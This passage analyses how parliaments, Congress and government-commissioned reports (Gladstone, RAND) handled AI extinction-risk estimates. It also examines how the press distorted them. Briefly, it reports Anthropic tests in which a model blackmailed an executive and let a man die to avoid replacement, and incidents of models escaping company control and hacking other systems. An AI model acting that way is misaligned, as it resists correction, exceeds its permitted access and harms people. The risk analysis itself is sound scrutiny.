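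The committee seems to have been influenced most by a worry about who benefits from talk of extinction. In an earlier chapter, it discussed regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. It reported concern that people with a narrow view of catastrophic risk, often those who had built the models, were dominating the debate. Andreessen Horowitz, Casado's firm, warned in its submission against letting large AI companies become a protected cartel because of "speculative claims of AI risk". The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, feared that companies would distract policymakers with improbable dangers. In paragraph 154, the committee wrote that existential concerns distract from more immediate risks, citing Andreessen Horowitz and a lawyer at Clifford Chance.

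This was a reasonable concern, and it supports the advice to spend more effort on fraud, child abuse images and disinformation. But Andreessen Horowitz, as an investor in technology companies, had its own reasons to want fewer rules. Motives were a poor guide to the size of the risk here, as they were at Schumer's forum.

### The Lords debate of November 2024

When peers debated the report on 21 November 2024, the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell of Beeston, defended its overall assessment, according to Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). She said AI would not lead to the societal collapse suggested by some of the gloomiest commentators, and that the greatest danger was failing to seize its opportunities. She still wanted better early warning of biological attacks, destructive cyber weapons and infrastructure failures.

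Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat who had not served on the committee, gave the main speech criticising its treatment of existential risk. He said that only seven of the 259 paragraphs covered the subject, and that he wasn't willing to rely on the hope that concern would decline. He had discussed the danger with Hinton, who was also worried that people would lose control of AI. When Strasburger asked him for good news, Hinton answered that it was a good time to be 76. Strasburger did not quote a percentage from Hinton.

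Strasburger's argument did not depend on a probability estimate. He said that even if the probability is very low, the outcome is so terrible and irreversible that governments can't just hope it doesn't happen. He quoted the astronomer Lord Rees, who had compared spending on such dangers to paying for fire insurance on a house. To show that the probability is above zero, and so to argue for action, Strasburger cited the phrase "non-zero likelihood", which the committee had used to reassure people.

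With about 8 billion people alive, Ng's estimate of 1 in 10 million over a century implies an average of 800 deaths, which would be a single "significant" event on the National Risk Register's scale. A 5 percent chance of everyone dying implies 400 million. Strasburger was right that both numbers justify doing something, at least if the measure is cheap and would lower the risk, but they justify very different amounts of spending and regulation. Insurers can set a fair premium because they have records of how often houses burn down. Nobody has such records for extinction, so the comparison with insurance supports paying something but doesn't show how much.

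The argument also needs some reason to take a particular danger seriously, since people can imagine endless ways for the world to end. If a terrible outcome and a chance above zero were enough, the black hole scare that Omaar described to US senators would also qualify. Strasburger offered Hinton's judgement as his reason. A numerical estimate was also available to peers. In *Three lines of defence*, Ord had given an earlier Lords committee a "rough personal" estimate of about 1 in 10 for a catastrophe from unaligned AI within 100 years.

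Lord Knight of Weymouth, who joined the committee after it had finished the report, agreed that a catastrophe wasn't imminent but said that AI could pose an extinction risk. He cited world leaders, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies, but again gave no figure. Griffiths said he had objected at the start of the inquiry when Wooldridge urged members to keep their focus on the positive. He recalled Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who left the wartime project to build an atomic bomb, and argued that legislators need warnings from the scientists developing a technology. Baroness Wheatcroft, another member, disagreed and warned against letting a "climate of fear" develop.

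The science minister, Lord Vallance of Balham, replied that experts hotly debate the existential threat. He said LeCun had called the fears "preposterously ridiculous", Hinton had said it was time to confront the danger, and Hassabis favoured a middle way. These three opinions show that experts disagree, but not how many researchers hold each view. Even an imperfect survey would have helped with that. Hassabis's middle way, as Vallance described it, was about how to manage AI and didn't address how likely it is to kill people.

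Vallance didn't dispute Strasburger's reasoning. He said a central government team was monitoring AI risks and that, in the long term, it must consider whether and when "autonomous harm" would emerge. He also promised binding requirements for the few companies developing the most advanced models.

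## Risk reports commissioned by governments

In December 2023, the same month Schumer asked his guests for a p(doom), the small company Gladstone AI put a similar question to a handful of researchers at leading AI companies. Their answers ranged from 4 to 20 percent, and Gladstone included them in a report for the US State Department. Taken literally, these estimates are far more alarming than the similar figures from Hinton and the surveys, because they covered only the year 2024.

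According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation invited bids for a report in October 2022. The bureau already dealt with chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and wanted help deciding whether to monitor AI as well. Gladstone, which briefs government employees on AI and is run by the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, won the $250,000 contract. It delivered the 247-page report on 26 February 2024.

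Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) wrote in *Defense in Depth* that more than 200 people informed their work over thirteen months, including officials, security experts and contacts at AI companies. They warned that people could use advanced AI as a weapon and that its developers could lose control of it. In their executive summary, they give no probability and call the degree of risk "highly uncertain". DailyAI noted that the full report was available on request, so many people probably learned of the 4 to 20 percent figure from journalists or from the authors' posts on X.

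### What Gladstone asked, and whom

Public accounts of the poll differ. Egan's *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene* described it for CNN, and Krietzberg's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024) did so for TheStreet, a financial news site that had reviewed the full report. *On the Gladstone Report* (2024), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted Edouard Harris's own summary from X.

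| Account | Who answered | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan | AI experts at leading companies | An AI incident leading to "global and irreversible effects" | 2024 |
| Krietzberg | A handful of technical sources, later given as 5 to 10 people | AI leading to "global and irreversible effects" | Not stated |
| Edouard Harris, quoted by Mowshowitz | A handful of AI researchers | Ending up "on a path to a catastrophic AI outcome" | 2024 |

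The two journalists quote the same phrase for the outcome, so it very probably comes from the report. Harris's version concerns a different question. An incident with global and irreversible effects in 2024 would have been visible by the end of that year or soon after. But the world could have started on a path to catastrophe in 2024 without anyone noticing, for example if a company had begun research that led to a disaster in 2035.

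Neither wording specifies how bad the outcome must be. Harris and colleagues define catastrophic risks as the risks of catastrophic events "up to and including" human extinction, which sets no lower limit. "Global and irreversible" could also describe an event that kills nobody. Edouard Harris told TIME that a company can't reverse a decision to publish a model for anyone to download, and Egan quotes an employee of an AI company who feared that publishing a particular future model could "break democracy". If some of the people polled had events like that in mind, their answers weren't estimates of the risk of extinction or a comparable disaster.

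Mowshowitz interpreted the figures similarly. He wrote that a 4 to 20 percent chance of an existential disaster in a single year would be "crazy high". He found the bottom of the range believable for a merely catastrophic event, which he took to mean more than 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage. He wouldn't have bet against such an event at 26 to 1, which implies a chance of just under 4 percent.

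According to Krietzberg, one of the Harris brothers later wrote on X that the team had asked only "5-10" people and that the 20 percent figure was "slightly more anomalous", which suggests that most answers were well below it. He added that people working on the most advanced systems had given higher numbers "in every case".

That pattern might be real even in such a small group. If three of eight people worked on the most advanced systems, the probability that they would give the three highest answers by chance is 1 in 56. For two people out of five, it is 1 in 10. If the pattern is real, those researchers may have known something that their colleagues didn't, or people who expect AI to become very powerful may be more likely to seek out that work.

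Gladstone sensibly asked employees in private because it was concerned that AI companies might exaggerate how soon they would build more capable systems, and anonymous researchers have less reason to do so. But anonymity doesn't make the group representative. Edouard Harris wrote that many technical researchers were far more worried than their employers admitted, and that many had come forward to share stories on condition of anonymity. People who come forward are likely to be more worried than those who stay silent. AI Impacts, by contrast, invited researchers without knowing their opinions. Egan reports that Gladstone described the estimates as informal and probably subject to significant bias.

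### What the end of 2024 showed

No AI incident with global and irreversible effects is known to have happened in 2024. This is only weak evidence against the estimates, because even an estimate of 20 percent left an 80 percent chance of no such incident that year.

That person gave a quiet year a probability of 80 percent. Someone who put the chance at 1 in 2,000, roughly the yearly rate implied by a 5 percent risk over a century, would have given it 99.95 percent. A quiet year therefore favours the second estimate by a factor of only 1.25. If the first estimate had been 4 percent, the factor would be 1.04, which is almost no evidence. If researchers had given 20 percent every year for ten years and nothing had happened, the factor would be about 9, and there would be good reason to distrust them.

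Harris's wording makes the result even less informative. Anyone who thinks competition between AI companies is leading to disaster can say the world was already on that path in 2024, and nobody can yet show otherwise. The forecast was more precise than a p(doom) because it had a date, but the vague outcome removed most of that advantage.

Because of their date, Gladstone's figures also imply a much higher risk than they seem to beside other estimates. If the risk stayed constant, 4 percent a year would add up to about 34 percent over ten years, and 20 percent a year would add up to 89 percent. Egan's article also includes Hinton's estimate of a 10 percent chance of human extinction within three decades, or about 0.35 percent a year, which is less than a tenth of Gladstone's lowest figure. A reader who sees 4, 10 and 20 percent in one article could easily conclude that the experts roughly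 agree.

The same article also reports that 42 percent of chief executives at a Yale summit said AI had the potential to destroy humanity in five to ten years. This figure is the share of executives who thought destruction was possible, not the probability of destruction.

### How the press retold the Gladstone report

The press quoted the report's phrase "extinction-level threat to the human species" more than its percentages. TIME, which had the story first, reported that AI could cause such a threat in the worst case, and didn't mention the poll. DailyAI left out "in the worst case" and wrote that new safety measures were needed to prevent the threat. It also reproduced a post by William Falcon, head of Lightning AI, who attributed to TIME the claim that open-source AI "will cause" an extinction-level event. His post changed a worst-case possibility about advanced AI in general into a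 prediction about open-source models.

Headlines also made the report sound more official than it was. Fox Business, drawing on TIME's copy of the report, ran *US-funded report issues urgent AI warning of 'uncontrollable' systems turning on humans*, and the CNN and TIME headlines both mentioned that the government had commissioned it. According to its first page, the report doesn't reflect the views of the State Department or the US government, and an official repeated this to Egan.

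Egan began his article with the 200 interviews, as Gladstone did in presenting its work, and gave the percentages later without saying how many people had answered. A hurried reader would probably think that 200 experts had estimated the risk. Krietzberg avoided this by saying how many had answered, but he didn't say that the estimates covered twelve months.

The interviews also seem less varied as evidence than the total suggests, judging by the references in Harris and colleagues' executive summary. Of the 14 references, six are statements by OpenAI, Anthropic or people who worked there, including Amodei's written testimony for the July 2023 Senate hearing. Five are news articles about what the heads of AI companies had said or what a company was planning. Two refer to an earlier survey of the technology by Harris and colleagues, and one is a theoretical paper on why AI systems might seek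 power. None is a poll of researchers. Gladstone interviewed employees partly to check their companies' claims, but the companies were still its main published source.

### Strong measures on an uncertain risk

Other official papers that gave no number mostly recommended research, monitoring or safety tests. Harris and colleagues recommended much stricter measures. According to TIME, these included making it illegal to train AI models with more than a certain amount of computing power and creating a new agency whose permission companies would need to train and release advanced models. They also suggested urgently considering a ban on publishing the inner workings of powerful models, with prison as a possible penalty. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, thought the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the limit on training.

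The report describes its measures as "proportionate to the magnitude and urgency of the risk", and it also states that excessive regulation might damage innovation and competitiveness. Readers can't check whether the measures are proportionate without some idea of how likely the harm is. The report's only probability estimate came from five to ten people who may not have been thinking of the same event.

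Harris and colleagues, however, based their proposed rules on an "AI breakout timeline" rather than on the probability. This is the time somebody would need to train a system from scratch that matched the best existing one. In their example, regulators would restrict chips and other inputs so that matching GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, took at least 18 months even under worst-case assumptions. This would give officials a fixed time to react, however likely a catastrophe was. In a reply to Mowshowitz's post, the Gladstone team stressed that all the numerical thresholds were only examples.

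The approach avoids an unreliable estimate, but somebody must first decide that the danger justifies the cost. For that decision, Harris and colleagues relied on "theoretical arguments guided by experiments on today's less capable AI systems", as quoted by Krietzberg. They admitted that this method had significant limitations and that there was no direct evidence on whether a future AGI would behave dangerously or safely.

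Critics focused on this gap. Krietzberg quoted an earlier remark by Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had advised the White House, that there is "no science" in claims of extinction risk. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, thought AGI was a long way off but liked several of the proposals, especially better security at the companies. Mowshowitz judged that the report would not persuade an informed sceptic, a criticism that carries some weight because he already agreed with most of its findings.

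### AI beside asteroids and volcanoes

In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, Congress required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. Their agencies commissioned the assessment from a research centre that the non-profit RAND runs for the Department of Homeland Security.

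In the resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), Willis, Narayanan and colleagues covered six dangers and promised estimates of likelihood "where feasible". The table gives the likelihoods from their summary, with the rates for natural hazards converted to the 30-year period named in the Act.

| Danger | Likelihood given by RAND | Chance in 30 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
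| Asteroid about 30 m wide, destroying a city | Once in 100 years | 26% |
| Asteroid about 300 m wide, devastating a country | Once in 100,000 years | 0.03% |
| Asteroid about 3 km wide, devastating the world | Once in 10 million years | 0.0003% |
| Volcanic supereruption | Once in 15,000 years | 0.2% |
| Warming of more than 4°C | Less than 1% | – |
| Nuclear war | Negligible to more than 80% this century | – |
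| Severe pandemic | No figure | – |
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | – |

The rates at the top of the table come from physical evidence. Geologists can count and date craters and volcanic deposits, and astronomers can observe asteroids that pass near the Earth. For AI, Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence about likelihood or consequences, and little rigorous modelling to use instead.

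"Deep uncertainty", a term from decision analysis, usually refers to situations in which people don't know, or can't agree on, how likely the possible outcomes are. Willis and colleagues wrote that the likelihood of a catastrophe involving AI depends on human decisions about the safety and use of AI systems, among many other factors. Russell had made much the same point to Schumer when he called the threat a decision problem.

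Dependence on human decisions can't fully explain why AI has no number, because nuclear war depends on them too. Willis and colleagues point this out, but they reported the range of published estimates for nuclear war and could have done the same for AI. Ng's figure of 1 in 10 million and Hendrycks's figure of above 80 percent, both from 2023, are about as far apart as "negligible" and "greater than 80%". An official can learn almost nothing about the true risk of nuclear war from its range, but the range does show how little the estimates can be trusted, and a range for AI would have done the same.

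Leaving out a probability for AI also avoided a misleading comparison. If RAND had put the 5 percent median from the AI Impacts surveys in the same column, AI would have appeared 25 times as dangerous as supereruptions and almost 17,000 times as dangerous as the largest asteroids. Those ratios would have compared opinions about an unlimited period with 30-year probabilities based on physical records. The outcomes also differ, because a supereruption needn't kill everyone or permanently disempower the survivors.

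A separate figure for AI would also overlap with other rows. The first consequence Willis and colleagues list for AI is that it "amplifies existing catastrophic risks", including nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They add that it could destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure, and might lead to human disempowerment. If somebody used a chatbot to make a virus that caused a pandemic, the deaths would belong in both the AI and pandemic rows, and anyone adding up the six probabilities would count them twice.

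The report includes a diagram that compares dangers by geographic reach and quality of evidence. It plots "unaligned artificial general intelligence" separately from AI's effects on existing risks. This is more informative than a single p(doom) because the two call for different responses. Better control of dangerous pathogens would help against an AI-assisted pandemic but not against a machine that resists being switched off. However, the diagram is a qualitative illustration and doesn't give probabilities.

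Willis and colleagues concluded that global catastrophic risk as a whole had been rising and would probably rise further in the coming decade. For AI, they wrote that uncertainties made it difficult to determine the extent of any change with confidence.

The uncertainty limited what they could offer emergency planners. For nuclear war they listed stockpiles of food and medicine, and for supervolcanoes they listed warnings and evacuations, though they knew of no credible way to prevent an eruption. For AI they listed many ways to prevent harm, including human oversight of important decisions, the ability to withdraw a faulty system, and a pause in development until safety protocols exist. But they wrote that planning for response and recovery was "not applicable" because the pathways and outcomes were too uncertain.

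Harris and colleagues at Gladstone had given the State Department the opposite advice a few months earlier, recommending that officials develop warning signs for AI incidents and contingency plans based on scenarios. Their advice seems better on this point because planners can prepare for a cyberattack on the power grid without knowing every way an AI disaster could happen, and many of those preparations would be useful whoever or whatever caused the attack. RAND's own finding that AI makes existing dangers worse implies that existing emergency plans would cover part of the risk.

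### Guesses, ratings and descriptions of disagreement

Government reports also commonly describe expert disagreement instead of giving a measured risk. In its October 2023 discussion paper, for example, the UK government wrote that many experts thought loss of control very unlikely, while many others thought it a real possibility. Officials wrote the paper for a summit that also led governments to commission a larger review from outside experts, the International AI Safety Report. Bengio chairs the report, which had an interim edition in 2024, a first full edition in 2025 and a second in February 2026.

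Suppose that a new restriction would cost $50 billion and would halve the chance of an AI disaster costing $1 trillion in the coming year. The restriction is worth its cost if that chance is above 10 percent. It would save an average of $20 billion at 4 percent, the low end of the insiders' range in Gladstone's report, and $100 billion at 20 percent, the high end. An official could therefore justify either adopting or rejecting the restriction by quoting one end of the range.

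RAND's rating of "deeply uncertain" makes that kind of selective quotation harder, because nobody can turn it into a percentage. But it can also mislead officials who are used to ranking dangers by expected losses. They may treat a missing estimate as zero and spend their money on the hazards that have numbers, even though poor evidence about a danger doesn't mean the danger is small.

Describing disagreement guards against that mistake by making clear that some informed people consider the danger serious, but without a survey it doesn't show how many do.

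Officials could also have combined these methods. RAND's summary table has one column for likelihood and another for the quality of the evidence. In that format, the likelihood column would have listed Gladstone's figure as "4 to 20 percent in 2024, outcome loosely defined", and the evidence column would have listed its source as "five to ten employees of AI companies, asked informally".

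## Congress in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 a congressman showed his colleagues a film clip, which he introduced as coming from *The Matrix*, to warn them about losing control of AI. In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, for the same purpose, read out Hinton's p(doom) estimate of 10 to 20 percent on a public livestream. He asked whether it was exaggerated, and two of his four guests answered with higher numbers. Schumer had also asked for p(doom) figures in 2023, but behind closed doors.

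### A film clip and a blackmail test

The film clip was part of a hearing that the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held on 25 June 2025. The official transcript is titled *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). The witnesses were Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defence think tank, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. None of them gave a catastrophe estimate in his opening statement, and no estimate came up while the first eleven members asked their questions.

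Two of the witnesses had ties to published risk estimates. Beall was a co-author of the Gladstone report, which gave 4 to 20 percent, though those estimates had expired at the end of 2024. Clark's chief executive, Amodei, had publicly put the risk at 10 to 25 percent. In *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), Clark's two main points were that the United States can win the race to build powerful AI and that it also has to get safety right. Like Amodei in 2023, he gave the committee dates, saying that an AI system comparable to "a country of geniuses in a data center" could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027. The wording "could be buildable" makes the claim hard to refute, because the lack of such a system in 2027 wouldn't show that nobody could have built one.

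Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played the clip. He also displayed a reported remark from OpenAI about wanting to build a bunker before releasing AGI. Beall soon referred back to this remark, but he described purchases instead of a wish, saying that the architects of AI "are purchasing remote bunkers".

Members mostly discussed laboratory tests instead of quoting probabilities. Clark described one in which Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company. Emails implied that the company would soon replace the model, and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In some scenarios, Claude tried to blackmail him. Clark said that models from every major AI company behaved similarly when tested, but that Anthropic had created an extreme situation and hadn't yet seen this behaviour in the real world. Krishnamoorthi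 asked about another Anthropic test, in which a model could avoid being replaced by letting a man named Kyle die, and Clark confirmed that the model had chosen to save itself.

These tests are good evidence that a model can act against the wishes of the people running it. But they don't give a probability of catastrophe, because the experimenters chose the situation. Even if every run had ended in blackmail, the tests wouldn't show how often a model will be in a similar situation outside the laboratory, with enough power to do lasting harm.

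Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, came closest to asking for an estimate. He said he was disturbed that his computer might turn on him and use his banking data, and he asked whether he should be worried. Clark said no, because AI companies do this kind of safety research and publish it, but Dunn replied that he wasn't sure he felt "a lot better".

In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Mowshowitz objected that publishing research doesn't explain why nobody should worry. He was right, since publishing a result informs people of a danger without removing it. He also quoted the commentator Peter Wildeford, who thought Congress had never discussed AGI so seriously. Mowshowitz was less impressed by the start of the hearing and complained that the clip wasn't from *The Matrix*.

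Jill Tokuda of Hawaii did use the range "10 to 20 percent", but for the share of white-collar jobs that AI might eliminate. She credited a colleague, Shontel Brown, who had asked about workers without giving that figure.

### The case for speed

Mahnken thought that Americans already talked too much about what could go wrong. He accepted that AI carries serious risks, as nuclear technology did, but he worried more that Americans would "tie ourselves in knots" and let China overtake the United States. He suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation. He also told the committee that it was difficult, if not impossible, to predict how the competition over AI would develop. If so, confident claims about the risk are equally doubtful whether they describe it as small or large.

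Dusty Johnson of South Dakota said that the testimony had probably scared many members, but he saw safety and speed as conflicting goals. Clark disagreed, saying that airbags and seat belts had helped sell more cars and that safer AI would sell better too. Mahnken, asked the same question, said that too much emphasis on safety could "absolutely" slow the country down. Both can be right, because making a chatbot more reliable may help sales, while pausing development would not.

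Beall used nuclear power to argue for modest, early rules. He said lax regulation had allowed an accident, and the reaction was so severe that the country lost much of the benefit of nuclear energy. Clark also feared that an accident would lead to extreme overregulation. This argument should appeal to people who care mainly about growth, even if they don't believe AI could kill everyone.

Ritchie Torres of New York wanted to pursue AI with the urgency of the Manhattan Project. He argued that the first country to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would probably become the superpower of the century. That assumes the country stays in control of it. Somebody who greatly feared Chinese dominance could reasonably want to race if the chance of losing control were 1 percent, but if it were above 50 percent, the winner would be more likely to lose control than to rule.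 The case for racing therefore depends heavily on this probability, which Torres didn't ask the witnesses to estimate.

### "I don't think it's going to kill us"

On 16 April 2026, a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power" with company executives and academics. The main account is *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026), a news report that Newsday ran and that Min, one of the participants, posted on his website. It quotes no probability estimates.

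Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel believed "in any way" that the country might be engineering its own destruction. Robert Atkinson told lawmakers, "I don't think it's going to kill us," and added that the government should seriously fund AI safety research because people need to know much more about how the models work. Atkinson founded the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, the think tank whose representative at Schumer's forum, Omaar, had compared AI fears to the black hole scare.

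Crane asked whether destruction was possible, and Atkinson replied with what he expected to happen. Someone who accepted Ng's figure of 1 in 10 million could have given the same answer, as could someone who put the risk at 5 or even 20 percent. Atkinson was plainly less worried than Hinton, but his remark can't be compared with Hinton's figure as an estimate of the risk.

Dave Min, a California Democrat, feared "a revolution" if Congress didn't prepare for AI's effects on people in members' districts. Maxwell Frost of Florida doubted that Congress would pass sensible rules in time, and imagined finding the house on fire in ten years. Many members brought up Mythos, a new model that Anthropic was limiting access to because it could apparently break into the computer systems of banks and government agencies. Members could discuss this concern without a forecast because it was about what the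 company said its model could already do.

### Was Hinton exaggerating?

Sanders held his panel on the evening of 29 April. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reports that the discussion lasted roughly 75 minutes and was livestreamed from the Capitol. Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Krueger of the University of Montreal took part in person. Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University, joined online.

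This event was almost certainly not a formal hearing. *The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, describes him as bringing the scientists together and names no committee. Xue's institute, Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, calls the event a "public meeting" in *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). No other member of Congress speaks in the recording, judging by the machine-made captions in FindTube's *The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation*.

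The confusion comes partly from Citizen Portal's *Experts tell Senate HELP committee unchecked AI development could threaten humanity* (2026), an AI-generated summary. It describes the panel as a session of the Senate's health and education committee, whose members "pressed" the experts. Sanders was that committee's senior minority member, not its chairman. A reader relying on the summary would think the committee had taken formal testimony on whether Hinton's estimate was right.

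In his opening remarks, Sanders quoted five people and two public statements on the dangers of advanced AI, including the Statement on AI Risk. Only the quotation from Hinton contained a probability. Sanders also cited a prediction by Hassabis that the AI revolution would be ten times bigger than the industrial revolution and ten times faster, and concluded that it could have 100 times the impact. Under that prediction, the impact per year would be 100 times as large, but the total impact would be only ten times as large.

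He then asked whether Hinton was exaggerating with his estimate of 10 to 20 percent, or whether the computer scientist Andrew Yao was exaggerating when he spoke of "existential risks". Because he asked about both claims together, and Yao's included no number, a panelist could say that nobody was exaggerating without endorsing Hinton's estimate. He had also invited people who were unlikely to call the warnings overblown. He introduced Tegmark as the organiser of the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, and Krueger as the initiator of the Statement on AI Risk.

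| Speaker | Figure | Outcome | Condition | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders, quoting Hinton | 10–20% | AI wipes out humanity | None stated | Hinton's personal estimate |
| Tegmark | "A lot higher than 20%" | End of civilisation "as we know it" | Completely unregulated AI | His own judgement, citing a paper |
| Krueger | Above 50% | Not specified | Nobody acts | His own judgement |
| Krueger, on Hinton | About 50% | Not specified | None stated | Hinton's view before he allows for other experts' |
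| Krueger, on surveys | At least 10%, according to most experts | Extinction or something equally bad | None stated | Surveys he didn't name |
| Zeng | None | – | – | – |
| Xue | None | – | – | – |

Tegmark said that Hinton and Yao were "sugar coating it", but his estimate doesn't contradict Hinton's. It was for a different event, the end of civilisation as we know it, which many people could survive. It also assumed completely unregulated development, a condition that Sanders hadn't attached to Hinton's figure.

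Tegmark said that his opinion was based on a paper his group had recently published at NeurIPS. He didn't name it, but it was probably the group's study of how often weaker AI systems succeed in overseeing stronger ones in test games. That study measured success rates, not the probability of a catastrophe. Calculating that probability from the success rates would also require estimates of how well the games represent real oversight, whether companies would rely on that method alone, and how often a failure would end in disaster. Tegmark went on to explain his answer without returning to the paper. He pointed out that companies openly want to build machines that outperform people at every job, and told Sanders to visit the Washington zoo and see which species was in the cages.

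The zoo comparison, like the arguments Bengio and Russell made to senators in 2023, explains why control might fail but does not show how likely that is. Tegmark's figure is best treated as a personal estimate.

Krueger told Sanders that Hinton personally put the risk at about 50 percent and had given the lower figure, which Sanders had just read out, only out of regard for other experts' views. Krueger's own estimate was above 50 percent "if we don't do anything".

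He also said that multiple surveys, presumably meaning those by AI Impacts, show that most AI experts publishing in the top venues give at least a 10 percent chance to extinction or something equally bad. He described the outcome more accurately than people usually do, but "most" overstated the results available that April. In the 2023 edition, then the latest, a bare majority of respondents reached 10 percent on only one of the three versions of the question. The edition published in September 2026, five months after he spoke, found a bare majority of respondents doing so across all three.

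Later in the discussion, Krueger said that even a 10 percent chance of extinction in the next ten years would be "insane". The figure was hypothetical, not a survey result. The extinction questions in the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys had either no time limit or a limit of 100 years.

### The panelists without a number

Zeng agreed that the danger was real and said that there was no scientific evidence of a way to keep superintelligence safe. He also cited Kurt Gödel's and Alan Turing's work on the limits of mathematical proof, and inferred that a provably 100 percent safe AI may be impossible. Even if he is right, that is very little evidence about the size of the risk, because nobody can prove that a bridge is 100 percent safe either, and the chance that it will collapse may still be tiny.

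Zeng and Krueger agreed with the warning but disagreed about what superintelligence would probably do. Krueger thought it would most likely drive people to extinction, as people have done to other species. Zeng called AI a mirror of human behaviour, and thought that if people learned to treat other animals better, they might be able to build a "super altruistic" machine. He still wanted developers to change how they design AI.

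Sanders asked Xue whether countries had cooperated effectively, not about Hinton's figure. Xue answered that their efforts were fragmented, partly because the risks were so uncertain. Broadband Breakfast nonetheless reported that all four panelists agreed that warnings such as Hinton's were not overstated. According to the captions, Tegmark mentioned a poll in which 95 percent of Americans opposed an uncontrolled race to superintelligence, but Broadband Breakfast credited Sanders with citing it.

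Tegmark also retold the blackmail story. In his version the target was the chief executive, and the machine "came up with the idea itself". He left out Clark's qualifications that the model had done this only in some scenarios and that Anthropic had designed an extreme test.

Nobody on the panel argued that 10 to 20 percent was too high, and the event's best-known critics objected instead to the inclusion of scientists from China. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen criticised Sanders for this. Sanders replied that if President Trump could sit down with President Xi, scientists from the two countries could talk too. Zeng and Xue's presence was some evidence against Mahnken's suspicion that nobody in China was discussing the risks. Xue described Chinese rules for generative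 AI and safety commitments that Chinese companies had signed, but neither he nor Zeng could show how worried the Chinese government was about extinction.

Xue rejected the idea of a race between the United States and China, the premise of most of the June 2025 hearing. He said that new companies from other countries might overtake today's leaders, and that both governments would benefit from working together on safety. Tegmark also criticized the idea, saying that whoever built superintelligence first would merely be the first to lose control of it.

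### Incidents in August, percentages in September

In an August letter to Altman, Amodei and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, Sanders (2026) demanded a pause in AI development, citing recent incidents rather than any probability. He wrote that an OpenAI model had escaped the company's control the month before and hacked into another company's computers, and that Anthropic and Meta had since reported similar escapes. He added that AI had created new viruses for the first time. He quoted each company's past promise to stop or pause under certain conditions, and argued that those conditions now applied.

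That is a stronger argument to put to a company than a p(doom) such as Hinton's, which an executive can dismiss as a guess. The company can't easily dismiss an escape it reported or a promise it published. The argument is weaker as evidence of extinction risk, since a model that breaks into a computer system is still very far from one that could kill everyone. Sanders moved quickly from the first kind of model to the second when he wrote of "potentially cataclysmic results".

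On 3 September Sanders announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. His partner in the House was Greg Casar of Texas. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that the pause would last until a new federal regulator had set rules for AI safety. In a Data for Progress poll of just over 1,300 likely voters, 68 percent supported the proposal and 25 percent opposed it. Among Republicans, 63 percent supported it. These percentages measure support for a policy, which a voter could favour because of jobs or data centres without expecting a catastrophe.

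Days after the announcement, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

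Hubinger's estimate is clearer than most because it specifies both an outcome and a period. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that "the risk from present models is low", so he evidently attributed most of the 10 percent risk to systems that nobody had built yet. If the risk were spread evenly over the ten years, it would be about 1 percent a year, a quarter of the lowest figure in Gladstone's poll of company insiders.

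That qualification also makes Hubinger's answer compatible with that of his Anthropic colleague Clark, who had told Dunn not to worry. Dunn had asked about his own computer and bank details, and Clark answered about the behaviour of models that companies were already testing, while Hubinger's answer was about the next decade. But a member of Congress who had heard only Clark's answer would not have known that the head of a safety team at the same company could consider extinction that likely.

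Axios printed Hubinger's estimate beside those of Hinton, Musk and Amodei to show that influential people in AI had made similar statements for years. It noted that people at AI companies can use a 10 percent p(doom) as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while the public takes it as a safety warning. It compared the figure to Boeing's head of safety announcing a one in ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe. However, a Boeing engineer could support such a statement with test data and accident records, which Hubinger did not have for superintelligence.

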